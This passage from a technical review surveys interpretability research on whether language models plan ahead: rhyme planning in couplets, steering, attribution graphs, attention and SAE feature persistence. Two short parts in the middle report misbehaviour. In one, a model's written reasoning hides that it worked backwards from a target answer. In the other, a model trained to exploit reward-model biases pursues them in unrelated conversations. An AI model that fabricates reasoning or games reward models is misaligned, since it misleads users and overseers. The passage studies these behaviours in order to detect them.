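| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

When the newline's activations come from the other run, the original rhyme word is still in the text, so the model has two conflicting sources for the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme matched the newline's activations rather than the word in the text about two times in three. The figures for the last word don't separate its direct effect from its effect through the newline, because changing the last word's activations also changes the newline's.

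Replacing the activations at tokens after the newline never switched the rhyme, and the probes did worse at these tokens. Together, these results suggest that the model stores the rhyme at the end of the first line and retrieves it when needed. The replacement result alone wouldn't rule out a plan carried at every position, since changing one copy might make no difference while many others stayed intact.

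In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads account for most of the handoff from the rhyme word to the newline. They are in layers 28 and 30, just before the newline's influence peaks. At the newline, three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the top three. Replacing all five switched 46% of completions, which is 73% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. When Ma and Rui changed only what the heads read from the rhyme word, the figure rose to 57%, or 90% of the full effect. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the newline.

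The choice of layer therefore matters as much as the choice of token when using a per-token dictionary on this model. The activation to inspect is the last word's below about layer 30 and the newline's above it. An SAE trained on the wrong layer could miss the plan at the newline even if its features were perfect.

### Whether the rhyme shapes the line

A model could pass all of these tests without planning in the full sense. It might write most of the second line without taking the rhyme into account, and only then look up the required sound and pick a word that fits. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results can't rule this out.

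Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, also examined the words in between. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. To turn a couplet from one rhyme to another, they computed a steering vector

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, at a chosen layer and position, over 85 first lines that end in the rhyme. They added the vector at one token only and let the model write on. Steering at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as reliably as the correct one did without steering.

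To test whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the line before it and the rhyme word, then had the model complete what was left. For example, one model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", so it was given only "And stood for years, enduring every". This fragment has no earlier line to rhyme with, so if the model still tends to end it with a word that rhymes with "brick", the words in the fragment must have led up to that sound. All 23 models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines did to theirs, so the vector had changed the earlier words as well as the rhyme.

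This is good evidence of backward planning, but it doesn't show how early in the line the planning begins, because a model that settles on "trick" only when it writes "enduring every" would give the same result.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. When they steered couplets through transcoder features, the steered lines did not suit the new rhyme clearly better than the original lines did. However, they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden any effect the line itself had on that choice. Maar and colleagues removed that influence. Even so, the disagreement makes it hard to say how much Qwen models plan their couplets.

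The two couplet studies mostly agree on where the plan is kept. Every model responded to steering at the last word, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. Size alone can't explain the handoff, since Gemma 2 9B has it and the larger Gemma 3 12B does not.

Maar and colleagues traced how the rhyme influences the second line in Gemma2 9B. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the first line's last word and newline from every token of the second line, but they affect the model's predictions only at certain tokens, usually towards the end. In four example couplets, the researchers set only these two heads' outputs to the values they would have under steering. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations, which is what one would expect if later tokens retrieved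 a stored plan through attention.

Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B could still plan its rhymes well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the newline alone. Only blocking both did serious damage, so "held at one position" is a slightly too narrow description. The newline is therefore sufficient to redirect the rhyme but not necessary for it, and a feature at one of the two tokens can matter even if removing it changes nothing.

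The stored information also seems to be more about sound than about a particular word. Maar and colleagues changed the newline to try to steer a couplet towards "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. The probability of the chosen word moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, much less than when they steered between different sounds. Someone who searches the newline's code for a "night" feature could find none even though a feature for the sound is active.

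### Answers, stories and paragraphs

Plans are harder to locate outside poetry. Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, using pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Adding a vector at the end of the question changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, so some information about the answer affects the article before the model writes the answer.

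Steering did not fully replace the answers. When a question strongly suggested one noun, the steered model gave the other far less often than it would have if asked about it directly. Maar and colleagues suggest that the answer is probably distributed across positions and layers. Another possible explanation is that the question's words still point to the original noun, and the model can recompute the answer at later tokens by attending to them. Steering worked better on neutral questions, whose words favour neither noun, but both explanations fit that result, so the experiment doesn't establish that the plan is spread over positions.

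A smaller experiment tested whether steering changes the planned answer or only the grammar. The question was how many keys were left after four of seven were lost. Steering Gemma3 27B at the question mark made it write "is" instead of "are" 93% of the time, and answer "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1". In this example, at least, the vector must have changed the number as well as the verb. Across all the questions, it changed the number in fewer than one case in ten.

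In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that models plan their whole response. They base this on simple probes trained on a model's representation of the prompt, before it had written any of its response. The probes could predict the response's length, its number of reasoning steps, the choice of a character in a story and the multiple-choice answer given at the end.

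Hanna and Ameisen tested one of these cases causally. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, as in the original study. They then replaced that token's activations, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most it kept its original choice. The text before the animal also rarely prepared for it. For example, one story described a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

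This result supports their objection that information can be readable without being used. It doesn't show that the models had no plan for the animal. A model could have chosen the same animal again from the first sentence, which was still in the context, or have stored its choice at an earlier token that the patch didn't change. The test only rules out that the last token alone determines the animal. Llama-3-8B, the only model in both studies, also responded to the patch more than the others did.

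Ma and Rui's couplets make the stronger case for the objection. In the large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme is readable at the newline, but replacing everything at that position barely changes the rhyme the model writes. Here too, the model can still get the rhyme from the original rhyme word. But the same replacement redirects Gemma-3-27B even though the original rhyme word is still available, so the test can detect a plan at the newline when a model relies on one. The worry about Gemma is the reverse, that a plan that works when researchers insert it may not be one the model normally uses. Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment reduces that worry a little, since the model led up to its rhymes best when it could attend to both tokens.

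Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, look for paragraph-scale plans. They take activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the double newline between paragraphs, try to reconstruct the next paragraph from them, and compare the result with the real one for subject, entities and detail. A paragraph break, like the end of a line of verse, is a natural place for a model to hold a plan. But reconstruction, like probing, can pick up the topic of the text so far instead of a plan. Halfway through an article on volcanoes, an activation at a paragraph break will contain a good deal of information about volcanoes, whether or not the model has decided what comes next. A better test would be to alter the activation and check whether the next paragraph changes to match.

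How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a small network to compress a model's computation over the text so far into a short code, and measures how much information that code carries about later tokens. The code was informative mainly about the next few tokens for strings generated by a formal grammar, but it stayed comparatively informative about tokens further ahead for paths through a graph, where an early wrong turn can make the goal unreachable. Because the code summarises the whole preceding text, this measure can't show where in that text a plan is stored.

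## Plans that per-token dictionaries have found

Probes and patching can locate a rhyme, but they reveal little about how a model stores it or uses it to write the line. Features can help with both, because people can label them and trace how one affects another. The best-known example is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Features for the rhyming word become active before the model starts the second line, and suppressing them makes it write a different line.

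### Attribution graphs

The code at a token lists the active features but doesn't show which of them affect what the model writes. To find out, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws an attribution graph, which shows how a model arrived at one token of its output. Each active feature at each position is a node. There are also nodes for the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and the errors, meaning whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. An edge from one node to another shows how much the first raises or lowers the second.

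The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which keeps the chains in the graph short. Each feature reads and writes at the same token position, so the transcoder is still a per-token dictionary. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features.

To draw the graph for a given text, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and add the errors back, so that the result matches the original exactly. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at the values they had in the original run. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the total input to feature $j$ is a sum over earlier nodes:

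$$h_j=\sum_i A_{i\to j},\qquad A_{i\to j}=z_i\,w_{i\to j}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of the earlier feature, and $w_{i\to j}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two. If the features are at different positions, every path runs through attention. A path through a single head, from position $s$ to position $t$, contributes

$$z_i\,\alpha_{ts}\,c_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight and $c_{ij}$ depends on the head's weights, the two features' directions and the fixed scaling factors. With a strength of 4, an attention weight of 0.5 and $c_{ij}=0.3$, the contribution is 0.6. If the head paid half as much attention to position $s$, it would be 0.3.

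Even a short text can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the substitute model, and the original model might produce the same output in a different way. Each graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of removing the first. Agreement worsens over many layers because small discrepancies accumulate.

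### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and the subject combining at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

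The graph leads back to the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it", active on the word "it", activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, and these promote "say rabbit" features at the token just before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features also appear in the graph for the word "like", in the middle of the second line, where they promote features for comparisons. This is backward planning, since "like a" sets up a comparison to an animal.

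When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They also tried a stronger change, suppressing the features for both words and activating a feature for "green" taken from another poem. They made this change at each position in turn, and it affected the last word only at the newline.

The planned-word features were also active only at the newline. This fits a plan held at one position, as in Gemma-3-27B.

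In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature at the newline, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme. One line they list as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

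The suppression experiment is better evidence of what the model normally does, because it removes a planned word that the model itself had represented. The injections show that Haiku will use a planned word if one is present at the newline, but not how often Haiku puts one there. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words. The graphs can't distinguish these explanations, but steering with averaged activations, as Maar and colleagues did, could help because it doesn't depend on a dictionary.

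The couplet is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all the behaviours they studied. The couplet shows that a per-token dictionary can reveal a plan, but it gives little evidence of how often one will.

### Working towards an answer or a standing goal

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, Haiku had a target answer for a problem and wrote out its reasoning towards it. The features in the graph showed a plan that the written reasoning concealed, in which Haiku worked backwards from the target answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

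Lindsey and colleagues also examined a version of the model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. One bias favoured responses that urge people to vote. Features for these biases were active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, even where the biases were irrelevant. In one conversation about law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations advised calling the emergency number and 56% encouraged voting. After they suppressed the bias features, the figures fell to 6% and 0%.

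This is a standing goal rather than a plan for a particular word, which makes it closer to a plan that persists across many tokens. The dictionary represented it even though the sparsity penalty applied again at each token where it was active. But the model's developers had deliberately trained the model to have this goal, and the researchers knew what to look for. A weaker goal that arose by accident could be much harder to find.

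### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

Haiku's weights are not public, and no one can learn how planning depends on size from a single model. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used attribution graphs to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each layer had its own ordinary transcoder with 163,840 features.

The test of the choice between "a" and "an" used descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". Recall is the share of cases needing a given article in which the model writes it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but only the 14-billion-parameter model reached that level for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a".

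On a similar task about how many animals remained, the small models produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They had worked out the number but not used it to choose the verb, so their failures don't come only from not knowing the answer.

To find planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the last word of the prompt, "is". Each feature also had to promote the planned word directly or have that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They then set these features to zero in the cases each model got right and multiplied them by five in the cases it got wrong.

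Setting the planning features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely there, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters, which often fail to write it without intervention. Multiplying random active features by five didn't help. Neither intervention on the planning features had much effect where the correct article was "a".

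The asymmetry probably arises because "a" is the default. If a model would write "a" regardless of the noun, an active "therapist" feature doesn't shape the article before "therapist", just as "Austin" doesn't shape the "is" before it. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the same kind of feature can therefore be part of a plan before "an" but fail the second condition before "a".

They also tested a simpler explanation. The direction of the "accountant" feature might overlap with the direction that makes the model write "an", in which case the feature would favour "an" directly, without the model first working out which article the noun needs. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, which left only this direct effect. Setting the features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes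 through other features, in particular those for "say an".

Hanna and Ameisen argue against the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and so isn't planning. They say the models choose the verb "is" in "is 1 dog left" in a similar way, and that phrase is much less plausible as a single unit.

The mid-sized models seem to have the right circuit but don't always activate it. When the four- and eight-billion-parameter models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". In the 14-billion-parameter model, many were active in both cases, so its remaining errors must have another cause.

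The method was less successful in other languages. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and changing them had little effect. These features often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

In Chinese, a noun needs a particular measure word before it, roughly as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". Swapping planning features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. The swaps worked about half as well when the other features were held fixed, so the rest of the effect must have passed through later computation. This was true even where the transcoders had no feature for that computation, and features for specific measure words were often missing from the graphs. Comparing swaps with and without the other features held fixed can therefore reveal that a dictionary is missing features,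 but not which ones.

### Rhymes in Qwen-3

To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics, then had the five smaller models complete them. The largest of the five produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when counting words that matched only in their vowels.

In the larger models, the graphs showed a different process from Haiku's. Features for the sound of the rhyme are active at the end of the first line. The sound "-ayed", for example, is split between a feature for the vowel and one for the final "d". The model then writes most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active and the model attends back to the first line, which activates similar sound features at the current token. These stay active until the model has written the rhyme.

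While writing the second line, the model at first holds the rhyme at the end of the first line, then carries it along over the last few tokens.

To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and those from another couplet by 7. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 40% of the new lines had the new rhyme, or 60% including lines where only the vowel matched. This is a fairly strong effect, since the model produces exact rhymes only 60% of the time without this intervention, and it implies that the models were choosing a sound in advance.

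Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the two largest models, the steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than lines the models wrote with random sampling did. But this divergence alone does not show that the new words lead up to the new rhyme, and the steered lines did not clearly suit it better.

Hanna and Ameisen also removed the last word from the steered lines and had the models complete them without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% when they completed their original lines. The drop could mean that the words in the original lines had set up the original rhyme, but the study included only couplets that the models rhymed correctly the first time, which raises the second figure. The results suggest that these models pick a rhyme ahead of time but seldom choose the earlier words in the line to lead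 up to it.

A few couplets did contain plans over shorter distances. In one, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the results contained the word, made sense and had preceding words adapted to fit it.

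The contrast with Haiku may reflect a real difference between the models, but the dictionaries differ too. Haiku's transcoder has features that write to many layers, while the Qwen-3 transcoders work one layer at a time. One dictionary could miss a specific word that a model represents weakly at the end of a line, even if the other would capture it.

### Improvising in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested the carrot couplet on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model. They set two conditions for a planning feature. First, its direction must promote a later token; they check whether that token is among those the feature raises most. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one intermediate token, and remove the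 later token from the output.

Testing every feature at every position would take too much computation. With 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, there are about 42 million combinations (the paper's figure, 4.2 million, is too small by a factor of ten). Nainani and colleagues first find a set of 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that accounts for most of the next prediction. They keep the combinations that promote a later token, test them in groups, and then search for the earliest position where the plan has an effect.

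Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features for sounds and for compulsion (as in "had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only at the last step. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

Gemma probably had no plan for the word "habit" that these dictionaries could detect, but it may have had a looser plan for how the line would sound. The first condition requires a feature that promotes the later word itself, and the sound features in Qwen-3 might fail it because they favour fragments shared by many words. Maar and colleagues, who steered without a dictionary, found that lines led up to their rhymes more often than expected by chance in every model they tested.

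The same model sometimes planned on programming problems. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that it solved. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model began its code with `digits`, which it then sorted. A feature for "sort" was already active at the indentation before the first line of code. Subtracting this feature made the model begin with `max_num =`, never sort the digits, and fail the tests. The model improvised on other tasks, and even at neighbouring tokens of the same program.

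Some of the other reported plans are less convincing. In a task that asks for a formula, the earliest planning feature for the number 2 is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions, more than 150 tokens before the formula. Activations there contain little besides the word and some nearby context, so subtracting a direction may damage the instructions rather than remove a decision about the formula, even if the resulting code is coherent. The "sort" feature is more convincing because it is in layer 17 and next to the code it affects.

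Nainani and colleagues excluded some doubtful cases, such as those where the later token already appears in the prompt or where steering produces nonsense. They also compared the model with its base version, which had not been instruction-tuned. The base model solved the tasks that called for improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It still showed some plans, so they conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

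### What the features leave out

Like the "accountant" features in Qwen-3, the features in Haiku's couplets don't indicate that the model is planning to use a word. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected also responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled. An active "rabbit" feature at the newline could therefore reflect a plan or just an association with the carrot in the first line.

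The code also doesn't show which candidate the model will choose. When Haiku reaches the newline, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active, but the next line can end with only one of them. Labeling a feature by where it is active can even mislead readers about its effect. Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that is active just before "rabbit" but makes the model less likely to write it.

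The codes also don't mark whether two positions follow the same plan. In Haiku's couplet, the plan involves "rabbit" features at the newline, comparison features in the middle of the line and "say rabbit" features near its end. These are separate dictionary entries, and no label or index connects them. Nor does a shared feature establish a shared plan, because the same feature can be active at two positions for unrelated reasons.

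An attribution graph supplies the missing connections, but only for one output token in one text. Researchers must choose which token to trace back from, which is easy for a rhyme but much harder for a goal that affects a whole conversation without ever appearing as a word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, though they note that little work has done this.

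The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show why the model attended to the newline rather than another token. This leaves out an essential part of how a plan held at one position works, because the plan has no effect unless later tokens retrieve it.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the omission makes some graphs almost useless. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows the obvious fact that this output depends on the earlier "Sally", but not how the model located that word, which is what needs explaining.

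### Why a later token looks back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to answer this question. Before a head distributes its attention, it computes a score for each earlier position. The score depends on the activation $x_q$ at the current position (the query) and the activation $x_k$ at the earlier one (the key):

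$$\text{score}=x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$$

If an SAE rewrites both activations as sums of features, with strengths $z$ and directions $d$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score}\approx\sum_i\sum_j z_{q,i}\,z_{k,j}\;d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j$$

Adding the terms for the SAE's offsets and errors makes the equation exact. A large term means that feature $i$ at the current token and feature $j$ at the earlier one together increase the head's attention to the earlier token. With 20 active features at each position, there are 400 pairs, which Kamath and colleagues sort by the size of their terms.

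They also need to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. The number of possible paths through attention between two layers grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and may hold only for the particular text being analyzed.

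In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads respond partly to a match between features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. The researchers removed this feature from the earlier "Sally", but only where the relevant heads computed their scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

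The method explains a head's attention scores better than the resulting attention, because positions compete for attention. Suppose the newline scores 5 and the only other position scores 3. The newline then gets 88% of the attention. If the other position scores 7 instead, the newline gets only 12%, even though its list of feature pairs is the same. Kamath and colleagues can also inspect the scores at other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. In many models, attention also depends on the distance between tokens, which the features may not contain.

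Their examples don't include the rhyming couplet, so they don't show what makes Haiku attend back to the newline. Hanna and Ameisen offer a partial answer for Qwen-3. When they multiplied the "end of line" features at the end of the first line by −5, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. Doing the same to the "near end of line" features in the second line had a similar effect. The lines remained fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models.

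These results suggest that a "near end of line" feature at the current token and an "end of line" feature at the earlier one work together to direct attention. Kamath and colleagues' method is designed to find such pairs. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen found the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most when they weakened the "near end of line" features. They then redirected only that attention to the first token of the text. The models rhymed less often, but still 20 to 30 percentage points more often than when the researchers changed the features themselves. The features therefore probably also act through other heads, or affect the rhyme without changing attention to the first line.

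## How long the features of standard dictionaries persist

Most of the plans found so far appeared at only a few tokens, such as the newline in Haiku's couplet. If a model instead carried a plan at every position, something in its activations would have to last from token to token. Ordinary features give some idea of whether a per-token dictionary would show such a lasting signal. After a feature becomes active, the signal along its direction tends to stay above average, in some cases for hundreds of tokens. But the feature itself may be inactive for much of that time, and the measurements don't distinguish a lasting plan from a lasting topic.

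### How activations depend on earlier text

Lubana and colleagues looked for structure over time in the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of their measurements estimates how many directions the activations occupy at a given position. They take the activations at position $t$ in many texts, scale each to length one, and compare them in pairs. The estimate is

$$D(t)=\frac{1}{\text{average of }(x_t\cdot x'_t)^2}$$

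where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different texts. If the activations were spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, the average would be 1/50 and $D(t)$ would be 50. In both models, $D(t)$ rises steadily with position.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts. But $D$ could also rise for another reason, because its formula doesn't subtract what all activations at a position have in common. Suppose a shared component makes up half of each activation's squared length, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions. $D$ is then about 4. If the shared component shrinks to 30%, $D$ rises to about 10.5, although the rest still covers the same 100 directions. A fixed sparsity budget would be a growing problem only if the number of concepts really increases.

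They also measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given distance depends on the token's position in the text. For both measurements, they made a stationary surrogate, an altered version of the data whose statistics don't change with position. For $D(t)$ they shuffled the positions within each text, and for the similarities they replaced each value with the average for that distance. The surrogate curves are flat by construction, so they are useful for comparison, but the evidence comes from the real curves.

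Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 tokens' activations can explain up to 80% of the current activation's variance. They chose the weights using the current activation, so this figure does not measure how well earlier activations predict it. When they trained a small attention module to build each activation from earlier ones, it explained only 29% to 40% of the variance.

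Some of the 80% would also arise by chance. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture 500/2,304, or about 22%, of a vector equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations favour some directions, so 500 tokens from an unrelated text would probably capture more than that. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline for this measurement but don't explain it in their methods description, and the stationary surrogates cover only the other two measurements. Repetition also contributes, because any 500 tokens of English contain most of the common words. The activation at an earlier "the" helps to reconstruct the activation at a later one, even if nothing persisted between them.

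To find out which part of this structure the codes capture, they split the activations of short stories into a slow and a fast part with about equal energy. They set the cutoff at one cycle per 20 tokens, a tenth of the highest frequency that a sequence of tokens can contain. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly the codes and each part arrange the same tokens. Three standard kinds of SAE scored 0.54 on the fast part and between 0.35 and 0.37 on the slow part. The codes therefore match the fast part better, but they still capture some of the slow part.

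These scores compare whole codes, so they could hide a single feature that persists. Suppose two tokens each have 20 active features of equal strength and share only the feature for a plan. The cosine similarity of their codes is 1/20, or 0.05. The plan feature could be active at every token of a passage while the codes looked almost unrelated, so persistence has to be measured for each feature separately.

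### Measuring how long a signal lasts

Luo and colleagues did this for two kinds of SAE that don't use the order of tokens. One allows an average of 20 active features per token across a batch. The other, a Matryoshka SAE, has the same limit but trains a small dictionary inside a larger one, which encourages the small one to learn general features. They trained both kinds on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The texts came from the Pile, a collection of English-language papers, web pages, books, code and online discussions.

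For a feature with direction $d$ of length one, the signal at token $t$ is the projection $p_t=d\cdot x_t$, which says how far the activation extends along that direction. Luo and colleagues compare the signal some number of tokens after the feature was active with the signal at the moment it was active. Both are measured from the feature's average over all tokens:

$$R(\text{lag})=\frac{\text{average signal at that lag}-\text{overall average}}{\text{average signal when active}-\text{overall average}}$$

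Suppose a feature's signal averages 2 over all tokens and 10 at tokens where the feature is active. If the signal 16 tokens later averages 4, then $R(16)=(4-2)/(10-2)=0.25$, so a quarter of the original rise remains. A value of 1 would mean the whole rise remains, and 0 would mean the signal is back to average.

The median of $R$ over features was high at a lag of 1 token and then fell, but in ordinary documents it was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag tested. This held for both models and both kinds of SAE.

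As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, never placing two from the same document next to each other. Each sentence stays intact, so whatever lasts only within a sentence should last just as long, but nothing continues from one sentence to the next. In these texts, the median fell to about zero well before the longest lag.

$R$ declines roughly as a power law, $R \propto \text{lag}^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ about 0.32 for ordinary documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control, which used joined sentences. When the lag grows sixteenfold, say from 4 to 64 tokens, $R$ falls to about 41% of its earlier value in ordinary documents and to 8% or 9% in the control. So most of what lasts over such distances depends on the document continuing.

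The measure leaves out some features that matter for plans. Luo and colleagues kept only features that were active at least 256 times in their texts, and a feature for a particular planned word may well be rarer. They also dropped features whose signal is hardly higher when active than on average, because the measure's denominator is then close to zero. This rule would exclude a feature that is equally active at every token, even though no feature could persist longer. If all the texts were conversations, it could also exclude the features for reward-model biases that Lindsey and colleagues found in every conversation.

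A raised signal also doesn't guarantee that the feature's own concept is present, because feature directions overlap. If another feature has a strength of 10 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $d$, it adds 3 to the signal along $d$. In an article about volcanoes, the signal for "lava" might stay high partly because features for ash and magma point in similar directions.

### A raised signal and an active feature

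Luo and colleagues say that the features of standard SAEs persist, but they measured the signal in the model's activations rather than the feature's strength in the code. A sparse code leaves out signals that are too weak at a given token, so a feature's strength can be zero while its signal is still above average.

The numerical example can be extended to show the difference. Assume for simplicity that the dictionary activates the feature when the signal exceeds 6. There are at least two ways for the signal to average 4 at a lag of 16 tokens:

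| | Signal 16 tokens later | $R(16)$ | Feature active again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faint signal remains | 4 in every case | 0.25 | Never |
| The concept comes up again | 10 in a quarter of cases, 2 in the rest | 0.25 | In a quarter of cases |

In the first row, the model retains information that doesn't appear in the codes. In the second, the model may retain nothing between activations, and the feature may become active again only because a text about volcanoes mentions lava again. The averages are identical, so $R$ doesn't distinguish the two cases. One remedy would be to compute $R$ only from later tokens where the feature is inactive, and to report separately how often it is active.

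A second experiment by Luo and colleagues bears on whether earlier codes could supply anything that the current code omits. They added the features from an earlier token to the SAE's reconstruction of an activation, multiplying each feature by its own fixed weight. For example, a feature with a strength of 10 at the previous token and a weight of 0.07 would add 0.7 along its direction. They fitted the weights separately for each lag on 200 documents and tested them on 100 others. The table shows how much of the reconstruction error this correction removed.

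| Model and SAE | One token back | Further back |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, standard | 0.89% | 0.22% at 32 tokens |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% at 32 tokens |
| Gemma-2-2B, both | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at 16 tokens |

At a lag of one token, between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive. So for most features, activity at one token predicts that the SAE's reconstruction at the next token will contain too little of that feature's direction, as expected if the SAE sometimes drops a feature whose signal is still present.

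The effect is real but tiny. The standard SAE for Gemma explains about 73% of the variance, so removing 0.4% of the remaining error recovers about 0.1% of the total. This is compatible with the 80% that Lubana and colleagues attribute to context, because the two figures measure different things. The SAE can capture much of what an activation shares with earlier ones from the current activation alone. The correction can add only what the SAE missed, and only along directions that were active at one particular earlier token, so it cannot make use of a faint plan that never entered any code.

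The control for this experiment is also weaker than the one for $R$. Luo and colleagues kept the same activations as targets but took the earlier features from the joined sentences, which are unrelated to those targets. The correction then made the reconstruction slightly worse, which shows that the gain depends on the real preceding text. But the real text differs from the control both within a sentence and across a document, and at a lag of one token, most of the gain could come from context within the sentence.

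Other researchers have also found signals that continue when they are too weak to activate a feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes two features in GPT-2 small, one that becomes more active towards the end of the context and one towards the beginning. Both are active on more than a third of tokens, and their low values appear to be cut off, probably because the encoder keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

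### Features that stay active

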